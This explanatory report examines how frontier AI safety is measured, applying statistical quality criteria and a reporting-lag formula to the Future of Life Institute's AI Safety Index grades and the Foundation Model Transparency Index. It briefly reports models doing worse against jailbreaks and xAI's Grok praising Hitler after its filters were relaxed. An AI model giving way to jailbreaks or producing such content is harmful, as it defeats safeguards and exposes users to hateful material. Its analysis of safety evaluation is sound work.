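# Indicators of safety progress at frontier AI developers: quality criteria and publication schedules

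## What safety indicators measure and how their quality is judged

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments, researchers and the public want to know whether these companies are becoming safer, meaning, roughly, that what they build and how they run are less likely to cause serious harm. Nobody can measure this directly, because serious harm is rare and leaves few events to count. Outsiders therefore track observable things that are probably related to safety, such as whether a company has published a policy on dangerous capabilities, how often its model refuses to help with a weapon, and how many incidents newspapers report.

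Several bodies now turn such observations into regular scores, grades and reports. Statisticians already worked through most of the questions about whether to believe such measures when they developed statistics on prices and unemployment. The newer difficulty is that the companies replace the systems being measured every few months.

### Indicators and composite indexes

An indicator is a defined observation, scored by a stated rule, that stands in for something not directly measurable. "By 1 March, Company X had published a document naming the test result at which it would stop training a model" is an indicator, unlike "Company X takes safety seriously", because two strangers could check it and would mostly agree. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission, explains that an indicator can show relative positions at one moment and,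 when measured at regular intervals, the direction of change. An indicator can be good for one of these uses and bad for the other. For example, a questionnaire rewritten every year may rank companies fairly each time without showing whether any of them has improved.

A composite index combines several indicators into one score or grade. In the AI Safety Index, for example, experts grade companies, while HELM Safety averages a language model's results on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule). Every composite depends on assumptions about what safety consists of and how much each part counts, and these assumptions can alone determine the ranking. In a hypothetical case, company A scores 9 out of 10 for openness and 3 for its models' behaviour in tests, while company B scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, A leads by 6 to 5.5. If test behaviour counts twice as much, the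 same scores put B ahead by 5.7 to 5. B also leads, by 5.5 to 5.2, if the weights stay equal but the index uses the geometric mean (here, the square root of the product), which is reduced more by a low score on either item.

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to combine indicators into a single composite score. Supporters think a composite can capture something real and that it gets the attention of the press and policymakers. Opponents would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The European Commission and OECD handbook does not settle the dispute, and it acknowledges that building a composite depends more on craftsmanship than on accepted scientific rules. The OECD, which publishes its own composites, warns that users often misread them when they cannot see how the numbers were calculated. For AI safety, the most serious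 drawback the handbook lists seems to be that a composite may hide a grave failing in one dimension. A company with excellent paperwork could score as moderately safe even if its model helps a stranger make a pathogen.

### Four things that get counted as safety progress

Published indicators of safety mix at least four different things.

Commitments are promises about future conduct. For example, several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities, limitations and areas of appropriate use (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). Practices are what a company does, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model before release to find out how it fails. Disclosures are what the company tells outsiders, for instance by publishing the red team's results. Outcomes are how the models behave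 in tests and in the world, where the evidence includes incidents of harm.

A safety promise sometimes leads to a practice, then to a publication, then to a safer model, but any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. A company can promise and not act, or test far more thoroughly than last year and publish nothing. It can also write a longer report about the same tests, or do everything it promised and find that the safeguards don't work.

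The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives mixed evidence of progress between 2024 and 2025. The share of surveyed businesses with no policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%, which looks like progress on commitments. But the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates what the builders of large models disclose, fell from 58 to 40, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents, up from 233.

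The three figures cover different things, so together they do not prove that frontier developers made more promises while growing more secretive and more dangerous. The survey covers businesses in many industries and has no respondents from China, so it offers little evidence about OpenAI or DeepSeek. The transparency index covers model builders. The incident count covers AI of every kind and counts very different events equally. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler after the company relaxed its filters. The same year, fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to trick his fans. Only the Grok case directly reflects a developer's decision about its own safeguards. Still, readers who saw just one of the three figures would form quite different impressions depending on which one they saw.

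Incident counts can rise because systems got worse, because more people use them, or because more people report incidents. Their level also depends heavily on who counts and how. Human editors check entries in the AI Incident Database, and its coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor scans news in many languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Both series rise steeply, as Stanford HAI points out, so the upward trend is probably real.

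What developers disclose can also differ from what they do. Stanford HAI checked which public benchmarks the developers of seven prominent models had reported results on. Nearly all reported results on shared capability tests. Most results were missing for nine tests of safety and responsibility, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. The developers do test internally, but they seldom publish results on a common set of tests, which outsiders would need to compare them. A sparse public record is therefore weak evidence that a developer does little safety testing, and no evidence that its testing is good.

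Outcome measures can also conflict. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

### The criteria of quality

Statisticians used to equate quality with accuracy, but they now define it more broadly as fitness for use. Accurate figures fall short of this standard if they arrive too late or nobody can obtain them. The European Statistics Code of Practice, which European authorities adopted in 2005, lists what users should expect from official statistics: relevance, accuracy, timeliness and punctuality, accessibility and clarity, comparability, and coherence. The European Commission and OECD handbook applied much the same list to composite indexes. Six criteria adapted from this tradition suit indicators of AI safety.

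Validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers define a phenomenon, choose tasks for it and score the results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites that review's finding that only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored better because it is safer or by chance.

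Validity has several parts, and a test can satisfy some but not others. A benchmark meant to show whether a model refuses dangerous requests should cover the relevant dangers (content validity). Its scores should agree with other tests of refusal (convergent validity) and should not merely track something else, such as general ability (discriminant validity). They should also predict what the model does when real users make such requests (predictive and ecological validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant checks to fifty-six benchmarks, and acknowledges that its findings could be used to argue against safety testing itself. However, flaws in a safety test are a reason to fix the test rather than to abandon testing.

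*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines the more basic question of whether there is a single thing to measure. People commonly treat HELM Safety's average score as a measurement of safety. One of its parts, HarmBench, is supposed to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. If one underlying trait drives the models' answers, one statistical dimension should account for which models pass which items; otherwise, the score combines several different traits. The paper also distinguishes validity from saturation, the point at which a test can no longer tell the best models apart because they solve nearly all of it. A saturated test may still measure the right thing in weaker models, but readers of safety reports mostly care about the strongest ones.

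Representativeness is how well the companies, models, settings and risks an indicator covers reflect the whole it describes. A ranking of only American companies leaves out the rest of the industry, and a test of last spring's model in English chat may reveal little about how this autumn's model behaves when running code on its own. The range of risks is easy to overlook. Kolt and colleagues observed in 2024 that incident databases record harms that have already happened and contain comparatively little about near misses or catastrophes. Benchmark builders also do not always sample carefully. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the benchmarks Bean's team reviewed relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever tasks were easily available.

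A result is reproducible if another party, given the same evidence and rules, would reach it too. To reproduce a test result, a second team needs the same tasks, scoring and model, including the model's settings. The research institute Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 in its data at low, medium, high and extra-high reasoning effort, so nobody can repeat a score with confidence if it was published for "GPT-5.2" with no setting attached. To reproduce an expert grade, a second panel scores the same documents against the same criteria and compares its marks with the first panel's. A reproducible result can still be wrong. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, a benchmark can return the same score every time while missing much of what it was supposed to cover.

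Data access refers to the kind of evidence an assessor can obtain. In the European code, accessibility concerns whether the public can obtain the finished statistics. For AI safety, the harder problem is obtaining the evidence behind the statistics, because the companies hold most of it and largely choose what to release.

| Kind of access | What an assessor can see | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|
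| Public documents | Published policies, and system cards (the reports on tests, limits and safeguards that developers publish with a model) | Anyone |
| Surveys | A company's own answers about its practices | Anyone can re-score published answers; few can confirm them |
| Ordinary model access | How a released model responds with its safeguards on | Anyone with an account, while the company still offers that version |
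| Privileged access | Unreleased models, or models with safeguards off | Testers with the same permission |
| Internal records | Logs, incident files, notes on who approved a release and why | The company, and whoever it or the law lets in |

Further down the table, the evidence is closer to actual practice, but fewer people can check it. Better methods alone do not remove this trade-off. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a compromise in which only governments would receive details of training runs. Risk assessments, incidents (including near misses) and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers if they contribute information themselves. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a new technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a capability, so it is unclear who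 should see it. The general public would receive none of this information, so most readers would have to trust what the experts say.

Reporting lag is the time from the evidence cut-off, the last date on which information could enter a report, to publication. It corresponds to what statisticians call timeliness. Eurostat's *Glossary:Timeliness* (2021) distinguishes timeliness from punctuality, the gap between the promised and actual publication dates, so a report published on schedule can still have a six-month reporting lag.

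The last criterion is comparability over time, which means that a difference between two editions reflects a change in the world rather than a change in the measurement. A stricter questionnaire, for example, can lower an average score just as much as a more secretive industry can. Changing an index's criteria or scale, known as rebasing, makes old and new scores incomparable unless the publisher links them, for example by scoring one year under both sets of rules. Rebasing is hard to avoid in AI because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a test that never changes soon stops being informative.

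Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. It measures ability rather than safety, but it illustrates a drawback of the method, which is that rankings can change between editions. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. In Epoch AI's later analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.29 to 161.00. A plausible cause is that Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds benchmarks, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July mentions seven additions that feed into the index. The gap is also tiny compared with the uncertainty, since both models have intervals of roughly 158 to 170. A claim in June that Anthropic had the lead was correct for that edition of the index, but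 may not hold beyond it.

### How old the evidence is

A report's age on the day of publication is not the age that matters to most of its readers. Call the reporting lag *L* and the publication interval, the time between one edition and the next, *T*. Someone who reads the report at a time *t* after publication relies on evidence of age *L + t*. On publication day that is *L*. Just before the next edition it has grown to *L + T*, and then it drops back to *L*. If readers arrive evenly over the interval, the average is halfway between:

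average evidence age = *L* + *T*/2

If a hypothetical report came out every six months with a lag of one month, its evidence would be one month old at publication, seven months old just before the next report, and four months old on average.

Under the formula, cutting the lag by a month makes the average reader's evidence a month younger, while shortening the interval between editions by a month makes it only half a month younger. More frequent editions cannot bring the age below *L*, so a publisher that doubles its output but keeps a slow review process gains less than it might expect. Evidence can also be older than the formula implies. A late edition adds its delay to the worst case. The cut-off is the date of the newest evidence, and much of a report's content may be a good deal older. People also go on citing an edition after its successor has appeared.

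Whether four months is old depends on how fast things change. Epoch AI has measured how long each model led its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of lead through June 2026, and the median lead since then has lasted about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise in the point estimate as a change, including rises well within the margin of error. If it counted only statistically significant rises, several leads would be moderately longer. Epoch also works out past leads from current scores. If Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had kept their June order, the count would be one higher, but neither method choice changes the general picture much.

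At that pace, the evidence in the hypothetical report is between two and three leading models out of date for the average reader, and about four for someone who reads it just before the next edition. A report with a one-month lag would have to appear about every five weeks to keep the average age of its evidence below the median lead of seven weeks.

Suppose a report's evidence ends on 1 January 2026, the report comes out on 1 February, and the next edition follows on 1 August. At the cut-off, Anthropic's most capable public model was Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, four days after publication, and had also released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 by 9 June. In late July, the report's test results would still cover none of these four models.

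Not every indicator goes out of date this quickly. A test score describes one model and loses most of its use when the company replaces that model. A company's rules for protecting whistleblowers may stay the same through ten releases, so a six-month-old description of them can still be correct. The European Commission and OECD handbook allows for this by tying timeliness to the period in which information is still of value and people can act on it. Seven weeks is a fair standard for evidence about what the leading models can do or will refuse to do, but it is much too strict for evidence about how a company governs itself.

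### Three kinds of schedule

A publisher can work to fixed dates, report when something happens, or update continuously.

The formula applies unchanged when publication dates are fixed. Readers know when to expect an edition and can notice when one is late, and a company cannot easily influence whether it faces scrutiny in a given edition. Each edition is a stable document that people can cite and check. The drawback is that the dates don't change in response to events, so a major release the day after the cut-off goes uncovered for a whole interval plus the lag.

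An event-triggered report is due after an event such as a model release or an accident, so *T* has no set value. Some legal duties to report incidents work this way. Evidence about a new model can be fresh when it matters most, as people decide whether to use the model, but it then ages until the next trigger. Much depends on how the trigger is defined and who applies it. If a company decides for itself whether an update counts as a new model, or whether a malfunction counts as an incident, it can delay or avoid a report without breaking any rule. When no report appears, outsiders can't readily tell whether nothing happened or the company didn't report it.

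Continuous updating, as on a public leaderboard, brings *T* close to zero, and evidence age falls to roughly the lag. This suits tests that a machine can run and score cheaply. It doesn't make expert panel judgements more current unless someone pays the panel to work year-round. Scores are also hardest to compare over time on this schedule, because old scores may change whenever the publisher adds data, as the swap at the top of Epoch's index showed. A publisher can prevent most of the confusion by keeping a dated snapshot of every version, so that readers can check a claim made in June against the June scores.

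## The AI Safety Index and its twice-yearly expert grades

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Since 2024 it has published the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies on the American school scale of A to F. The newest edition, Summer 2026, came out in early July. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition on 2 December 2025, so a winter edition could be due. But on 2 December 2026, the institute's home page still listed Summer 2026 as the newest edition.

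### How the institute produces the grades

To choose which companies to grade, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) started from the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It looked for companies that had released the most capable models, or had done so in the past and were still investing in new ones. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It selected nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral, the only newcomer. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it continues to invest heavily in frontier research.

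On 20 April the institute emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. xAI didn't, for the first time since the first edition. Meanwhile staff collected system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sorted them into grading sheets under 37 indicators in six domains:

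| Domain | Indicators | What the sheets cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, safeguards, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published policies on severe risks, judged with criteria from the nonprofit SaferAI |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
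| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure (one indicator) and whistleblowing (three) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying |

Evidence collection stopped on 3 June, and the sheets went to the seven reviewers the same day. The panel includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain. The institute converted letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus shifts the value by 0.3. It then took two averages:

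domain score = mean of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = mean of the six domain scores

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the results on 7 July, 87 days after the leaderboard snapshot.

The institute uses the word "indicator" more loosely than usual. Each indicator is a collection of facts about a company, with no rule for converting it into a score. The reviewer reads all the indicators in a domain, decides how much each matters, and assigns a single letter grade.

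The domains count equally in the overall score, although they contain very different numbers of indicators. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the three on whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of a company's overall score, and the four sets of safety benchmarks together only about 7%. Few people defining safety from scratch would choose those proportions. Reviewers can adjust for this within a domain, but they can't change how much the domain counts.

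### The grades and what changed since winter

The winter scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic came first again, and no company received a grade above C+. The last column is an outsider's attempt to reconstruct the summer scores from the published letter grades for each domain.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Average of summer domain letters |
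|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 | 0.23 |
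| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | n/a | 0.12 |

The letter grades are a poor guide to how much the scores changed. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 to 2.28, just below the 2.30 needed for a C+, and the scorecard marks the company with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far and Alibaba Cloud's nearly four times as far, but neither got an arrow because neither crossed a grade boundary. The institute itself seems to have confused OpenAI's grade, since its results table gives the company a C while the text directly above the table gives it a C+.

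The larger score changes are more believable. xAI and DeepSeek each lost about half a point, more than a full step on the scale. Meta gained about a fifth of a point and rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute names only xAI in its headline finding on decline, although DeepSeek fell slightly further.

Anthropic's overall score barely changed between the summer edition and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), but its grades in all six domains did. It dropped from B to C+ in Risk Assessment and from A- to B+ in Information Sharing, and rose one step in each of the other four domains. The gains and losses cancelled out, so someone who tracked only the total would miss them.

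One of those gains is odd. Anthropic's Safety Frameworks grade rose from C+ to B- even though the company had replaced a promise to pause development on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. A reviewer wrote in the same edition that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pause commitments too. The panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies' policies. Perhaps the added detail outweighed the lost promise for most reviewers, or perhaps only one of them cared much about the promise. Readers can't tell which from the published letter grades, and the two explanations imply very different verdicts on whether the company became safer.

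Existential Safety remained the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. In Risk Assessment, the reviewers complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The reviewers also found almost no independent review of the companies' own safety tests.

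### Whether an outsider could reach the same grades

In the summer index, every company's published score is higher than the average of its letter grades. Anthropic's six grades of C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+ convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. For the other companies, the gap ranges from 0.06 for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Z.ai.

Rounding down probably explains the discrepancy. All 17 overall scores in the two editions are consistent with giving a company the highest letter whose value it has fully reached. If the institute treats domain scores the same way, a published B- could represent anything from 2.70 to just under 3.00, and Anthropic's overall score could lie anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90. Its published score of 2.66 is within that range, and the other eight scores are also within theirs. There is therefore no sign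 of an averaging error, but outsiders can confirm a score only to within about a third of a point. The range is wider for companies with many Fs, since an F covers everything from zero to 0.7. This uncertainty is enough to change the order of companies. Alibaba Cloud ranks above Z.ai on letters alone, but the official scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01.

The Future of Life Institute could fix most of this by printing the domain scores to two decimals, which wouldn't reveal how any one reviewer voted. It would also help if it stated its scale consistently. The index's online edition gives values only for whole letters, so readers can't work out where a C+ begins.

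It is harder to find out whether a second panel would agree with the first, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality presumably makes it easier for reviewers to be blunt about powerful companies, but readers see only an average, so they don't know whether a C means seven reviewers near C or a split between B and D. Small disagreements matter when a score is near a grade boundary. If four reviewers graded OpenAI in some domain and two of them had marked it one step (0.3) higher, the domain score would have risen by 0.15 and the overall score by 0.025, enough for OpenAI to keep its C+. The panel changed slightly between the two editions, when Robert Trager of Oxford joined, and a change of that size could shift the score by this much even if OpenAI had done nothing.

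The grading instructions also leave room for disagreement. Reviewers get a written description of each grade, which is meant to hold companies to an absolute standard rather than rank them against one another. In Risk Assessment, a B requires both "robust assessments" and that serious harms are "well-controlled", so a company that tests its model thoroughly and finds that it can't control the dangers has no obvious grade. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information, too. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

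The index does much better at disclosing its evidence. The institute publishes the full grading sheets and survey answers, so anyone could have seven other experts grade the same material, which few opinion-based indexes allow.

Publishing the sheets also lets outsiders find mistakes, including two in the scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On HELM Safety, the model has an average of 0.87 but a score of 0.00 on social bias, one of the five component tests. The average would be 0.70 with the zero included and is 0.87 only without it, so the zero probably stands for a missing result. On AIR-Bench, another benchmark, the model's average of 0.77 is lower than all four of the category scores it summarises, which is impossible. Because reviewers choose their own weights, it is unclear how much either error affected Google DeepMind's C in Current Harms.

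The sheets also cover different models from the same company. For xAI, the tests for dangerous capabilities cover Grok 4.1, the entries on privacy and safeguards cover Grok 4.2, and the benchmark scores are for Grok 4.3. For DeepSeek, some sheets list V4 and others V3.2. Meta's Muse Spark has no score on any of the four sets of benchmarks, so Meta's D- in Current Harms must be based on the other five indicators, such as its record on children's safety. A company's grade therefore combines evidence about several products, and the mix varies by company.

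### How old the grades are

The Summer edition's reporting lag was 34 days, from 3 June to 7 July, which is quick for a process that depends on seven busy people. By 2 December, the edition's evidence was 26 weeks old.

Exactly 217 days, or 31 weeks, passed between the release of the Winter edition and the next. The Summer sheets repeat material from the Winter edition that includes a lawsuit filed in November 2025, so the Winter cut-off can't have been earlier than that month, and the lag from cut-off to release was at most 31 days. By the formula *L* + *T*/2, the average reader of the Winter grades relied on evidence between 15 and 20 weeks old. For someone who looked them up on 6 July, the evidence was at least 30 weeks old, and possibly 35.

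If the next edition takes as long as the last one did, the average delay for the Summer grades will be about 20 weeks, nearly three times the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays in front. More than three-quarters of that delay comes from the gap between editions, so asking the panel to grade faster would help little. A short update between editions, covering only the tests of new models, would help much more.

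The grades don't cover two models that appeared soon after the cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public within a week, in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. The report's introduction discusses both models, but the grades are based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The introduction also discusses at length Mythos, the Anthropic system that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, which wasn't the graded model either. A reader could easily assume that the C+ applies to the systems described in the introduction.

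The mismatch had grown by early December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported on the startup Gray Swan's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models. None of these models was public when the panel did its grading.

Fixed dates had a different effect on DeepSeek. The institute chose its companies in April, before DeepSeek V4 came out. DeepSeek had fallen out of the top ten and was kept in the index as a courtesy, but the panel then judged it partly on V4, which came out in time to be included in the evidence.

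Some of the evidence was already old at the 3 June cut-off. To assess the companies' technical safety research, the institute drew on AILabWatch, a tracker last updated more than eight months earlier, on 15 September 2025. The institute added later papers and companies that the tracker leaves out. Its information on xAI's safety tests came from a November 2025 document about a model at least two versions behind the one in the benchmark tables.

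OpenAI's safety framework, from April 2025, was older than either of these, but its age didn't matter because it was still the company's current policy.

### Objections

The most basic complaint is that the index confuses openness with safety. A whole domain measures how much companies share, and most of the evidence in the other five is also something a company chose to publish. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all got an F in Risk Assessment, and their sheets consist mainly of the words "Not Mentioned". The official meaning of that F is that there is no credible assessment and serious harm is uncontrolled, which is a much stronger claim than silence can support. In China, companies also have to submit security assessments to regulators, who don't necessarily publish them. (These rules don't require tests for the most extreme risks, so the hidden filings may not contain much that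 would raise the grade.)

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, and says it chose indicators that showed meaningful differences between companies. It also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in each domain, so that they don't judge Chinese companies purely by American norms.

Dropping the Information Sharing domain lowers every company's average but doesn't change the ranking by average domain grade. That is mildly reassuring about one domain, but disclosure could still drive the grades in the others. The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that didn't, which suggests that it might. Probably careful companies are more willing to answer, and answering also gives reviewers something to reward. Z.ai, for instance, got some credit for a safety team that it described in its survey response.

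Companies can also draw criticism by being candid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its model, and the panel criticised it after it admitted that testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Its competitors may do the same or worse, but the panel can't criticise them for details they haven't disclosed.

Press coverage overstates what a ranking of documented practice shows. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) described Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. The experts had given Anthropic a C+ and criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school in Iran, which the company had neither confirmed nor denied. Anthropic still received the highest grade in Current Harms,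 the domain that includes military use.

A second objection is that the institute can't check what companies tell it. The institute concedes this, saying that it must assume official reports are truthful and that this is a significant limitation given the stakes. Investigative journalism and whistleblowers fill some of the gaps, but they reveal only what leaks. The independence of the seven reviewers doesn't solve the problem either, because they grade material written mostly by the companies.

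Two indicators in Information Sharing raise a problem of self-interest. One credits companies for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and kept under control. A survey response at least gives the public new information. Endorsing the statement is a political position, and a company could reject it as unworkable and still take great care with its own models, or sign it without changing its practices.

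The effect on the scores is probably modest. With equal weights, going from an F to an A on both indicators would add 0.13 to a company's overall score. That is less than the 0.38 gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but more than four times the drop that took OpenAI below a C+. The institute could report both facts without counting them towards a grade, and the index would probably lose little.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, defended the survey to Axios by saying that it was already influencing discussions inside companies. He noted that more than half of the companies now take part, although there was little interest at first. The number responding has not grown since winter, however, when five of eight companies answered. In summer, five of nine did.

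Axios also noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. Reviewers who worry about catastrophic risk are likely to give every company lower grades, which casts more doubt on the claim that three companies fail than on the claim that Anthropic leads. A reader who thinks catastrophic risk is overblown can discount the Existential Safety grades and still use those for the other domains.

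Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models, which anyone can download and modify. The complaint has some merit, because companies lose marks on one indicator if users can strip out a model's safeguards, and this is nearly unavoidable with a downloadable model. But companies gain marks on another indicator if customers can run their best models privately, and only open models qualify. Z.ai also releases its best model openly and got a C- in Current Harms, against Mistral's F. Mistral had the worst average on all four sets of benchmarks and no published safety framework, so it would have done badly under almost any treatment of openness.

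### The case for judgement and for stable questions

The Index uses expert graders, even though a checklist would be easier to reproduce, mainly because checklists are easy to satisfy on paper. Meta's whistleblowing policy, for example, looks reasonable when scored clause by clause. But Meta was also enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. The reviewers could weigh the policy against this conduct, which a checklist of policy features would not have covered, and mark the company down. Expert judgement is also the only practical way to grade something like a plan for controlling superhuman AI, because there is no agreed test for one.

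This argument is strong for governance and for plans about the future, but weak for benchmark results, where reviewers lose information by converting scores into letter grades using a private method.

The institute has also been right to keep its questions mostly the same. It kept all 35 indicators from the Winter edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, both in the Current Harms domain. Because the additions affect only one domain, readers can check whether they caused a given change in score. For example, xAI got an F in Current Harms both times. An F covers a range of only 0.7, so that domain can account for at most 0.12 of the 0.52 fall in xAI's score. The rest came from domains where the questions hadn't changed.

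Reviewers may grade differently from one edition to the next even when the questions stay the same. In one edition, Z.ai's Risk Assessment grade fell from D+ to F, and DeepSeek's and Alibaba Cloud's fell from D to F. The three companies may have published less about their newer models, or the reviewers may have lost patience with companies that never publish anything and applied the same criteria more strictly. The institute could find out by mixing a few of the Winter sheets, with the names removed, into the next round of grading. If the panel gave them the same grades as before, the falls would reflect a change in the evidence rather than stricter marking.

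## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and its annual scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public about their main models. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities published it in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. "Foundation model" is their term for a large model that people can adapt to many uses. The index uses written rules to score companies, whereas the AI Safety Index relies on expert judgement. A company's score is the number of items, out of 100, that it discloses adequately.

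There is no sign yet of a 2026 edition. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (13 October 2026) still treated the 2025 edition as the latest. The 2026 paper by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, is the journal version of the December 2025 report, not a new edition.

### How a company earns a point

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 on the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks; and 36 on what happens once people use it. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would earn the point, and an example of a good answer.

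One indicator, "capabilities taxonomy", requires a company to publish "a list of capabilities that were specifically optimized for during post-training", the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Seven of the 13 companies did so. Others tended to list things their models could do without making clear whether the companies had trained for them.

Companies can earn some points by saying that they don't have the information requested. For example, a company that trains on rented computers may not know how much energy they used, and it can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the provider. This is fair to the company, but it means that even a score of 100 wouldn't guarantee that the public has all the information.

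Companies that take part get four to six weeks to write a report covering all 100 indicators. For the others, the team searches the company's own websites, documents and code. In 2025 the team also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, though people decided every score. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that people had overlooked, and on 8 it missed information that they had found. A single search evidently misses a lot, so a company may sometimes get a zero on an indicator only because nobody found the right document.

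Two team members score each indicator independently and then discuss any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Initial scores averaged about 31%, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time. The scorers closed about three-quarters of the gap between that level and perfect agreement, which is good. They were colleagues, though, so the figure doesn't show that a separate team would reach the same scores. Another team could test this, since Stanford publishes the rules and the company reports.

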